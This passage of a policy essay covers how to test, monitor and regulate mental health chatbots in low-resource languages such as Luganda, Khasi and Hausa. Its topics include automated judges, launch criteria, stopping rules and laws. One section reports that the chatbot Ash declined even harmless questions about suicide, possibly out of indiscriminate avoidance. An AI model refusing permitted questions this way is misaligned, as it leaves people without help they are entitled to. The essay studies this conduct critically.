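Neither tool is ready for Twi or Khasi. Belli and colleagues warn that VERA-MH's invented users reflect American life and that machine translation would lose the indirect ways people speak of suicide. VERA-MH also does not account for pop-up messages or staff who take over a conversation, and EMPATH's published tests used models alone, without the services built around them. A deployer can still borrow the structure of both tools: whole conversations, invented users with different levels of risk, and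 narrow questions that two people are likely to answer the same way.

### When the judge doesn't know the language

Vij and colleagues, who worked for government AI safety bodies in Singapore, Japan, Kenya, Canada and elsewhere, ran the widest comparison of human and automated judges across languages. They tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu. The prompts covered crime, privacy, copyright and attempts to bypass safeguards. Like IndicSafe, the exercise included no conversations about distress.

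Native speakers and an automated judge each rated every reply as acceptable or unacceptable. They disagreed on 18.9% of replies in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, and on 5% or less in four of the ten languages. The most common disagreement was over replies that opened with a warning but then gave harmful information, which the judge accepted because of the warning. Japanese has plenty of digital text, so a lack of data can't fully explain the disagreements.

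Kiswahili was among the four languages with low disagreement, but the Kenyan team still found basic errors. The judge marked a reply that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't") as a non-refusal. In Telugu, one model answered in English more than 75% of the time, and some replies were nonsense. Annotators marked many of these as harmless because they were unrelated to the question. That rule may be tolerable for a question about pirated films, but a scoring guide for mental health has to state that a nonsensical reply in a crisis is a failure.

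These results are limited because the models are old, most languages had a single run, and one person did all the Telugu scoring. The Japanese team also reports that annotators could see the automated verdict before giving their own, which may have increased agreement between the two. A chatbot team should hide the automated verdict from its annotators.

A model that handles a language badly is likely to judge replies in it badly too, because recognising a good reply takes the same knowledge as writing one. If it mistakes the Kampala student's load for housework, it will approve of a reply that offers her a timetable. It also can't tell that a word for suicide is insulting or that a sentence is too stiff for someone in despair to read. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) adds that models tend to favour their own writing. This matters more where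 only a few models can write the language, because the judge and the chatbot may then be the same model.

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave five models equivalent material to judge in 25 languages and measured how consistent their verdicts were across languages. Average agreement was only about 0.3, where 1 is perfect, and it was worst in low-resource languages. Larger models were not clearly better. Today's models are stronger than those five, but researchers often don't check how well they judge. Of the 33 studies in the *Challenges and Recommendations* survey, eight never compared the model's verdicts with human judgments or an accepted answer, and some others did so only in English, where the check is least needed.

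### Correcting the judge's count

If a team does use an automated judge, people have to measure its mistakes first. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) does this with the same two measures that describe a crisis detector, sensitivity and specificity. Suppose Luganda speakers score 220 replies and find 20 of them unsafe. The judge caught 12 of the 20 (60%) and wrongly flagged 4 of the 200 safe ones (2%). It then reads another 1,000 replies and flags 80. If *x* is the true share of unsafe replies, then:

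0.60 × *x* + 0.02 × (1 − *x*) = 0.08

The estimated rate of unsafe replies is 10.3%, or about 103 replies rather than 80. This estimate is rough because the judge's sensitivity was measured on only 20 unsafe replies. The real sensitivity could be anywhere between 39% and 78%, which would mean between 80 and 160 unsafe replies.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) builds this uncertainty into a pass mark. If the deployer wants to show that fewer than 5% of replies are unsafe, the formula requires this judge to flag fewer than about 28 of the 1,000. But the judge would wrongly flag about 20 even if every reply were safe, so only a nearly perfect chatbot could pass. The team would do better to have people score more replies. It also can't rely on error rates measured for the judge on another model or in another language. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026)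 warns against assuming that two models have the same error rates, and the assumption is even riskier for two languages.

For crisis scenarios, the simplest approach is to have people read every conversation. Running 300 scenarios five times each produces 1,500 conversations, which take 250 hours to read at ten minutes each. That is less than a third of one month's staff time in the earlier example of 50,000 users. An automated judge can help review the thousands of ordinary conversations a developer wants to test between versions.

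### Comparing with English

A chatbot may perform poorly in Luganda because it handles the language badly or because it performs poorly in every language. Running matching scenarios in English shows which explanation is right. A bilingual clinician should write the English scenarios in the words an English speaker with the same problem would use, because idioms translated word for word would be confusing.

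Suppose the service is tested on the same 100 crises in both languages and catches 95 in English and 87 in Luganda. It catches 85 in both languages, 10 only in English and 2 only in Luganda, and misses 3 in both. Miller recommends comparing the results scenario by scenario, which usually gives a more precise answer than comparing the two totals. The gap here is 8 points, with a plausible range of about 1 to 15. The comparison also shows which 10 scenarios need fixing only in Luganda and which 3 need fixing in both languages. A small gap isn't enough by itself, because a chatbot can be equally unsafe in both languages.

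### A small supervised pilot

The last step is a pilot with real users, because tests with invented users don't show what happens when people run out of mobile data, hand the phone to a brother or get annoyed with the chatbot and stop replying. A clinic or community group recruits perhaps 200 adults, who know that clinicians will read every conversation the same day. During the pilot, a clinician phones each participant and asks about suicidal thoughts in the participant's own language. The team can then compare each interview with what the participant wrote and how the detector responded, which begins to validate the detector locally. A translated questionnaire can't replace the interview unless someone has established its cut-off score locally.

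The pilot can show whether people write in the language the team expected, whether they understand the safety messages and whether staff answer in time. It is too small to prove that the service is safe. If none of the 200 users comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be 1.5%. If 0.5% of users have a crisis in a month, the team would expect to see only one crisis that month.

FarajaMH, a planned English and Swahili screening model, is one of the few projects that plan even this much validation in an African language. According to Wellcome, it will screen for depression, anxiety and psychosis using conversations, clinical notes and survey data from Kenya and Tanzania. The researchers will test its accuracy, usability and safety only in a controlled research setting. If it works, other teams will have a useful example of local validation, but they will still need to test how a chatbot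 that uses the screening model replies to people and refers them to care.

### Launch criteria

The levels in this table are proposals for a service that invites people to talk about their distress.

| What to test | Level needed to launch | What the level rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit statements of suicidal intent | No misses in 100 independent scenarios, with five runs each | Arithmetic gives the 3% limit, but accepting 3% is a judgement |
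| Indirect statements and idioms | At least 180 of 200 independent scenarios caught | Evidence that models miss these more often, but 90% is a judgement |
| Replies that give a method or encourage suicide | None in any run | Evidence that replies vary between runs, and a judgement that one is too many |
| Scoring | Speakers of the language read every crisis conversation | Evidence that automated judges overlook harmful replies |
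| Gap between English and the local language | No more than 5 points | Judgement |
| False alarms | Staff can read the expected number in time | Arithmetic, using the service's own test results |
| Staff alerts | 20 practice alarms, some at night, all answered in time | Judgement |
| Pilot | No serious harm to which the chatbot contributed, and a clinician speaks to everyone in crisis | Judgement |

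There is better evidence on how to test a chatbot than on where to set the pass mark. No study in a low-resource language has shown that a chatbot that catches 90% of indirect statements leads to fewer suicide attempts than one that catches 80%. Bentley and colleagues say that even for VERA-MH, nobody knows whether good results predict what happens to real users. Clinicians, speakers of the language and people who have been through a crisis should therefore agree on the pass marks before the test, when nobody knows which ones the chatbot would fail.

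A very small service could reasonably start with less testing. If it has 1,000 users and five crises a month, a 10% miss rate means one missed crisis every two months, and staff can read every conversation until they have more evidence. With 50,000 users and the same rates of crises and misses, the service would miss 25 crises a month. A charity might therefore test 60 crisis scenarios, launch to a few hundred people, and write the other 240 before it expands.

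If the service fails, the developers can fix it and retest it with scenarios they haven't seen. They can also launch something narrower, such as fixed lessons with buttons, in the languages where it failed. Developers of general-purpose assistants can run the same 300 crisis scenarios in each language they advertise and publish the results, including those for languages in which the assistant did badly.

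## Monitoring after launch and assigning responsibility

A chatbot that passes every test before launch can become unsafe a month later. The company that supplies its language model may release a new version, the helpline may lose its only Luganda counsellor, or students may pick up an expression that nobody on the team has heard. The operator therefore has to keep measuring how the service performs, and someone has to be responsible for acting on bad results.

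### What to track in each language

The operator should calculate each of these figures separately for every language.

| Measure | How to count it | What can make it misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Missed crises | Crises in the random review that raised no alarm, as a share of all crises in that sample | Dividing by all conversations, which makes any result look good because crises are rare |
| Time to human contact | From the user's message to the first reply from a person she can understand, for the slowest tenth as well as the median | Leaving out users whom staff never reached |
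| Completed referrals | Users who spoke to a helpline or saw a health worker, as a share of those who needed to | Counting the numbers shown or the links pressed |
| Complaints | Complaints per 1,000 users, and how long each took to resolve | A complaints form in English, which few people will fill in |
| Deaths and serious harm | Every known case, whatever the suspected cause | Hearing only about cases that reach the news |

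Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, reviewed 21 studies of generative mental health chatbots. Only two had a formal process for recording adverse events, meaning harm or possible harm to users during the study, and none defined the term. One recorded four cases of undesired behaviour, including a message that seemed to approve of a hangover. In the other, staff stepped in 13 times to correct the chatbot, for example after it gave unsuitable medical advice. Without a shared definition, nobody can tell from these counts which chatbot was safer.

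A workable definition of a reportable event would cover deaths, suicide attempts, self-harm that needed treatment, emergency psychiatric admissions, and violence or arrest after a user disclosed something to the service. Staff should record any such event that occurs within 30 days of a conversation, even if they see no connection with the chatbot, and leave the question of cause to a later review.

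Deaths are the hardest to count because the service may notice only that someone has stopped writing. It will learn of some through follow-up calls, the partner hospital and the trusted people users named at sign-up. If 10 in every 100,000 people in a country die by suicide each year, five suicides a year would be expected among 50,000 regular users even if the chatbot had no effect, and probably more because its users are distressed. A service that knows of none is probably not hearing about them. The number alone can't show whether the chatbot did harm, so a clinician and a speaker of the language should read the conversations that preceded each death.

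### Test results compared with 20,000 real conversations

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) evaluates Ash, a generative mental health chatbot, using both published safety tests and a review of real use. Four of the six researchers work for Ash's maker, Slingshot AI.

Stamatis and colleagues first compared the model behind Ash with six general-purpose models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, on four tests. Two of the tests could no longer distinguish the models because all of them gave safe replies nearly every time. In a third, 6.2% of Ash's replies were potentially harmful, compared with 18% to 52% for the others. The fourth measured how often a model directly answers questions about suicide. Ash seldom did so, even when the question was harmless. It answered about 5% of the least risky questions, while the GPT-5 models answered all of them. The researchers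 accept that Ash's reluctance could be sensible caution or indiscriminate avoidance. All the models ran without their usual instructions and safeguards, so the results don't show how the finished products compare.

The researchers then sampled 20,000 conversations from users who had agreed to share them for research. A language model checked each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Psychologists read any conversation that the model flagged but Ash's own crisis detector had not.

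| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Readings in which the judge had to flag a conversation | At least 1 of 4 | At least 3 of 4 |
| Conversations flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Already caught by Ash's detector | 300 | 156 |
| Sent to psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed as suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 45 | 35 |
| Confirmed, but Ash gave no crisis contact | 3 | 0 |

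The detector missed 80 confirmed cases, but the chat model still gave crisis contacts in 77 of them. This is good evidence for having two layers that can each respond to danger. One user had explained a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm, and when they later wrote only in that code, the detector missed it but the chat model recognised it. In Khasi, though, both layers might fail on the same idiom.

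Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38%, or 3 of the 800 flagged conversations. But the psychologists found no risk in 264 of these. Ash failed to give a contact in 3 of the 80 confirmed cases that the detector had missed, or nearly 4%.

The judge could also have missed cases, so clinicians read 600 random conversations without seeing the software's labels. Only six contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The judge had flagged all six, and Ash had given crisis contacts in each. Stamatis and colleagues calculate from this that Ash fails to give contacts to someone at risk in at most 0.5% of all conversations. But only 1% of the conversations involved risk, so a chatbot that failed to give contacts in half of those could stay within the limit. With only six cases, the judge's sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 100%. The researchers also counted a case as a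 success if Ash showed a crisis contact, whether or not anyone answered.

### Languages with few users and few reviewers

A service in Khasi could not copy this audit, because it would need years to collect 20,000 conversations, and a judge that performs poorly in Khasi would send the wrong ones to clinicians. Even Slingshot AI had too few psychologists to keep up with September's false alarms, so it made the judge's rule stricter in December. The change was probably safe for Ash, since none of the 318 conversations flagged only once or twice in September turned out to be a failure. A Khasi team could not assume the same, because a judge that handles idioms poorly might flag a real crisis only once, or never.

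A small service can read every conversation, which a large one can't. Reading 1,000 conversations a month takes about 50 hours and doesn't depend on a judge. If 1% of conversations involve a crisis, the team will have seen about 60 crises after six months. If the service missed none of them, its true miss rate is probably below 5%. Organisations that work in the same language could reach 60 crises sooner by pooling their counts, provided they agree on what a missed crisis is.

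Until then, pre-launch tests remain the best evidence about rare failures. Reviewers can improve them by turning each missed message into a new scenario, with the user's permission and with identifying details changed.

### When to retest

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new model version or new instructions | All crisis scenarios, in every language |
| A new translator or speech recogniser | All crisis scenarios, including voice notes |
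| Users from a new region, dialect or age group | Interviews about idioms, checks of the safety messages with new readers, and at least 60 new crisis scenarios |
| A helpline's new number, hours or staff | Test calls on the same day, in every language listed |
| A new law on suicide or on health records | A lawyer's check of the fixed messages and the rules for contacting others |

A new model version needs the full test because a change that improves the chatbot's English may worsen its Twi. MATRI, for example, launched with a different model from the one tested offline. An operator that rents a model should ask the supplier for a fixed version and advance notice of its withdrawal. The operator can also run 30 crisis scenarios every week to detect unannounced updates that make the service less safe. If an update caused the service to miss one crisis in five, it would almost certainly fail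 at least one of the 30.

Messages in new dialects usually start arriving without warning. For example, a radio presenter mentions the chatbot, and people in another district start writing to it. The first signs may be more messages that the software can't process, or reviewers saying they had to guess what someone meant.

A 2026 California act on children's use of chatbots will soon require operators to assess risks before new releases, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *California Made Chatbot Safety Auditable*.

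### When to stop

An operator should write its stopping rules before launch, because people find reasons to continue once a service has users and funders. No study has tested such rules for mental health chatbots. These are proposals:

- **Close the chat to new conversations** if nobody on duty can read the language, if alerts aren't reaching staff, or if no referral contact works.
- **Turn off generated replies in that language** after a single reply that explains a method or encourages suicide, or after a death or serious injury to which a reply may have contributed.
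- **Turn them off as well** if the service missed five or more of the last 20 crises found in the random review or, in a small service, in a reading of every conversation.

The last rule sets the limit at five missed crises out of 20 because a service that misses 10% of crises would reach that limit by chance only about 4% of the time, while one that misses 30% would reach it about three times in four. But a random sample can take months to produce 20 crises, so staff should investigate every missed crisis the same day. If two have the same cause, such as an idiom that the translator gets wrong, staff should fix it without waiting for more.

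When generated replies are turned off, users should still have the fixed messages, the help button and the staff, and reviewers should finish every open case. One named clinician should be able to order a stop at any hour without asking a manager. Generated replies should resume only after the service passes the launch tests again.

### Who is responsible for a purpose-built service

A purpose-built service may depend on an American model, a translation company, a Ugandan charity and a hospital's helpline. When something goes wrong, each can blame another. The simplest rule is that the operator, the organisation whose name users see, is responsible for the whole service. It chose the other parties and can, for example, require in writing that the model's supplier give notice of changes and that the helpline report how many calls it answers each month.

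An operator based abroad needs a local representative who can take complaints in the users' language and answer questions from the health ministry. The operator also needs a plan for closing the service, including who will phone people whose cases are still open after a grant ends.

### What the law requires

Most of the laws written specifically for these chatbots are American. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the state laws on companion chatbots, which most of the laws define as holding human-like conversations and keeping up a relationship over time. All 12 require a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. The laws in Colorado, Georgia and Oregon, which take effect in 2027, also require escalation when the signs are severe or repeated. The comparison lists no requirement in any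 state to test the protocol in the languages users write in.

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) shows what this omission means in practice. The bill is worded broadly enough that it may cover some general-purpose assistants. Operators must publish their crisis protocol and, from July 2027, report each year how many crisis referrals they sent. People injured by violations can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. If a man in Los Angeles writes in Hausa that he wants to die, a court might well decide that the law protects him, but the operator doesn't have to check whether its protocol works in Hausa. The annual count won't reveal the failure either, because it includes only referrals the chatbot sent, so missed crises lower it and false alarms raise it.

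Eichen and Leong (2026) report in *Adam's Law* that a California law signed in September 2026 also requires operators to either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* went further with therapy. It allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy, and they may not let AI communicate therapeutically with clients or detect their mental states. The act exempts peer support, religious counselling and self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy. A country with one psychiatrist per million people should be wary of copying it. The women of the Friendship Bench have no licence, and STARS depends on software and on helpers without professional qualifications. Such a law might make both illegal unless they fitted an exemption.

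The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has not yet set rules for generative chatbots. In August 2026, it asked for comments on a discussion paper about generative AI in medical devices (FDA, 2026). *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (Hall Render, 2026) notes that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. Draft guidance is among the agency's priorities for the fiscal year that began in October, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026) reports that the FDA had authorised 1,614 AI-enabled devices by September 2026, none of them a generative product for a mental health condition.

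The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). This may be reasonable for a product with a million English-speaking users, where problems will show up within weeks. For a chatbot with 1,000 Khasi-speaking users, the same problems could take years to show up, so thorough testing before launch matters more.

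In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) treats a chatbot as a medical device only if it has a medical purpose. The MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026) announced a regulatory sandbox, in which regulators and developers work out together how to evaluate such products.

South Africa may be the first African country with rules of this kind. SAHPRA's *South Africa, PATH, and Wellcome launch world's first AI framework* (2025) describes the medicines regulator's plan to specify how developers must evaluate mental health AI before marketing it. The regulator intends to extend the framework to other African countries. South Africa has 12 official languages, so a framework that accepted tests in English alone would leave out most people's first language.

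India, Kenya and Nigeria have data protection laws that cover what users write to a chatbot, but these laws govern how personal information is handled and don't cover crisis detection. India's 2023 act requires organisations that ask for consent to offer the notice in English or any of the 22 languages listed in the constitution. This rule shows that a legislature can impose a duty about language, but its fixed list leaves out smaller languages such as Khasi.

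| Place | Position in late 2026 | Does it mention users' languages? |
|---|---|---|
| California | Crisis protocol required for companion chatbots, with annual reports from 2027 | Not in Senate Bill 243 |
| New York | Crisis protocol and disclosure that the chatbot is AI | Tobey and colleagues list no such duty |
| Illinois | AI may not provide therapy; fines of up to $10,000 per violation | No |
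| US FDA | Discussion paper only | Not among the topics its announcement names |
| UK MHRA | Device rules for some chatbots; sandbox launched in November 2026 | Not in the sandbox announcement |
| South Africa | Framework in development | Only a general aim of "inclusivity" |
| India | Data protection act, with no crisis standard | Yes, for consent notices |

Even a regulator that wanted to set a language requirement would have no agreed measure to put in it. Olisaeloka and colleagues conclude that there is no consensus standard for how generative models should identify crises. They find that WHO and the British government agree on some minimum expectations: a chatbot should detect signs of crisis, match its response to the risk, avoid encouraging dependence and pass high-risk users to people who can help. These expectations don't specify how many crises a chatbot may miss, or in which languages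 missed crises must be counted.

An expert workshop in January 2026 came closer to the problem. More than 30 specialists met online with WHO's support, and WHO's *Towards responsible AI for mental health and well-being* (2026) lists their three recommendations:

1. Governments, health systems and companies should treat the use of generative AI as a public mental health concern, and their response should cover all generative AI, including tools not intended for mental health.
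2. Assessments and monitoring of AI should include its effects on mental health, both short-term and long-term, such as emotional dependence.
3. Mental health experts and people with lived experience should help design tools for mental health support, which should be "tailored to cultural, linguistic, and contextual factors".

One participant, Caroline Figueroa, also called for urgent agreement on crisis referral and on systems of accountability. The recommendations are not binding, but the first one matters a great deal for low-resource languages, where a general-purpose assistant may be the only chatbot people have.

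### A general-purpose assistant with no local operator

Tens of millions of people in Nigeria and Niger speak Hausa. If one of them gets a dangerous reply from a general-purpose assistant, there may be no local office to complain to. California's law applies to operators that serve users in California, so it doesn't clearly protect someone in Kano, Nigeria. The developer is the only party that can change how the assistant responds, which is the main reason to hold it responsible.

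**Developers should publish results by language.** The developer can run the crisis scenarios in Hausa and report how many the assistant missed. A Nigerian charity could then use the results to decide whether to recommend the assistant, and journalists could ask why one company's product does worse than another's. The other measures depend on this publication, although it doesn't directly protect anyone.

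A notice in Hausa could warn users that the assistant makes more mistakes in Hausa than in English and give a phone number that someone answers. Most people will forget a notice they saw at sign-up, so the assistant should repeat it when a user shows distress. A warning is still a weak safeguard, because someone in despair at midnight may have no other source of help.

In languages where the assistant has failed its tests, the developer can switch off role-play as a therapist or romantic partner and use fixed messages when a user shows signs of suicide risk. The assistant then remains available for tasks such as writing letters and helping with homework. It should not refuse every conversation in which a user is sad.

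The developer can fund local services, for example by paying a helpline to hire Hausa-speaking counsellors. Developers have also offered other kinds of support, such as the *Mental Health and AI Field Guide* (2025) from Google, Grand Challenges Canada and McKinsey Health Institute, which describes how organisations can use AI to train and supervise non-specialists. The guide may be useful to a programme like Shamiri, but it doesn't provide counsellors to take calls. A developer that donates to local services should still fix known faults in its assistant.

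A developer should do the first of these for every language with substantial use, then decide from the results how much of the rest is necessary.

### Would strict duties drive firms out of small languages?

Companies may respond to such duties by dropping languages that earn them little. Business groups make a similar argument about medical AI in general. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly designed rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents companies that would have to follow those rules, and it is concerned with the American market, not with languages like Hausa. But its argument also holds for those languages, because a test costs about the same whether a language has a thousand users or a million.

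A rough calculation suggests that this cost would burden small charities more than large developers. Suppose writing 300 crisis scenarios takes 300 hours and reading the results takes 250, at an average of $20 an hour. The first test in a language then costs $11,000, and each retest costs $5,000. For an assistant with a million Hausa users, the first test costs about a cent per user. A large developer could test 100 languages and retest each four times in a year for about $3 million. For a charity with 1,000 Khasi users, the first test would cost $11 per user, which might end the project.

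So the objection is weak for large developers but fairly strong for small operators. Small operators should share the cost, and their duties should match the size of their service. A health ministry or foundation could pay for one set of Khasi scenarios and lend it to every organisation that works in the language. A charity could start with fewer scenarios and read every conversation.

If the duties applied only to languages that a company advertises, a large developer could avoid them by deleting Hausa from its website while its assistant kept answering in Hausa. Users would face the same risks with less information. The duties should therefore depend on how many people write to the assistant in a language, perhaps starting at 10,000 a month. Below that number, the developer would still need checked crisis messages and a safe response when the software can't understand someone.

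If a company blocked a language completely, its speakers would lose help with school, work and health as well as emotional support. This is a reason to limit the duties to conversations about distress. The loss is much smaller if a firm withdraws only an untested "AI therapist", which may have been doing more harm than good.

Nobody yet knows how many companies would stop offering mental health chatbots in low-resource languages because of safety rules. Regulators could find out by requiring developers to report each language they restrict or drop, with the reason and the number of users affected. If a rule did push out useful services, regulators could change the part that caused it.
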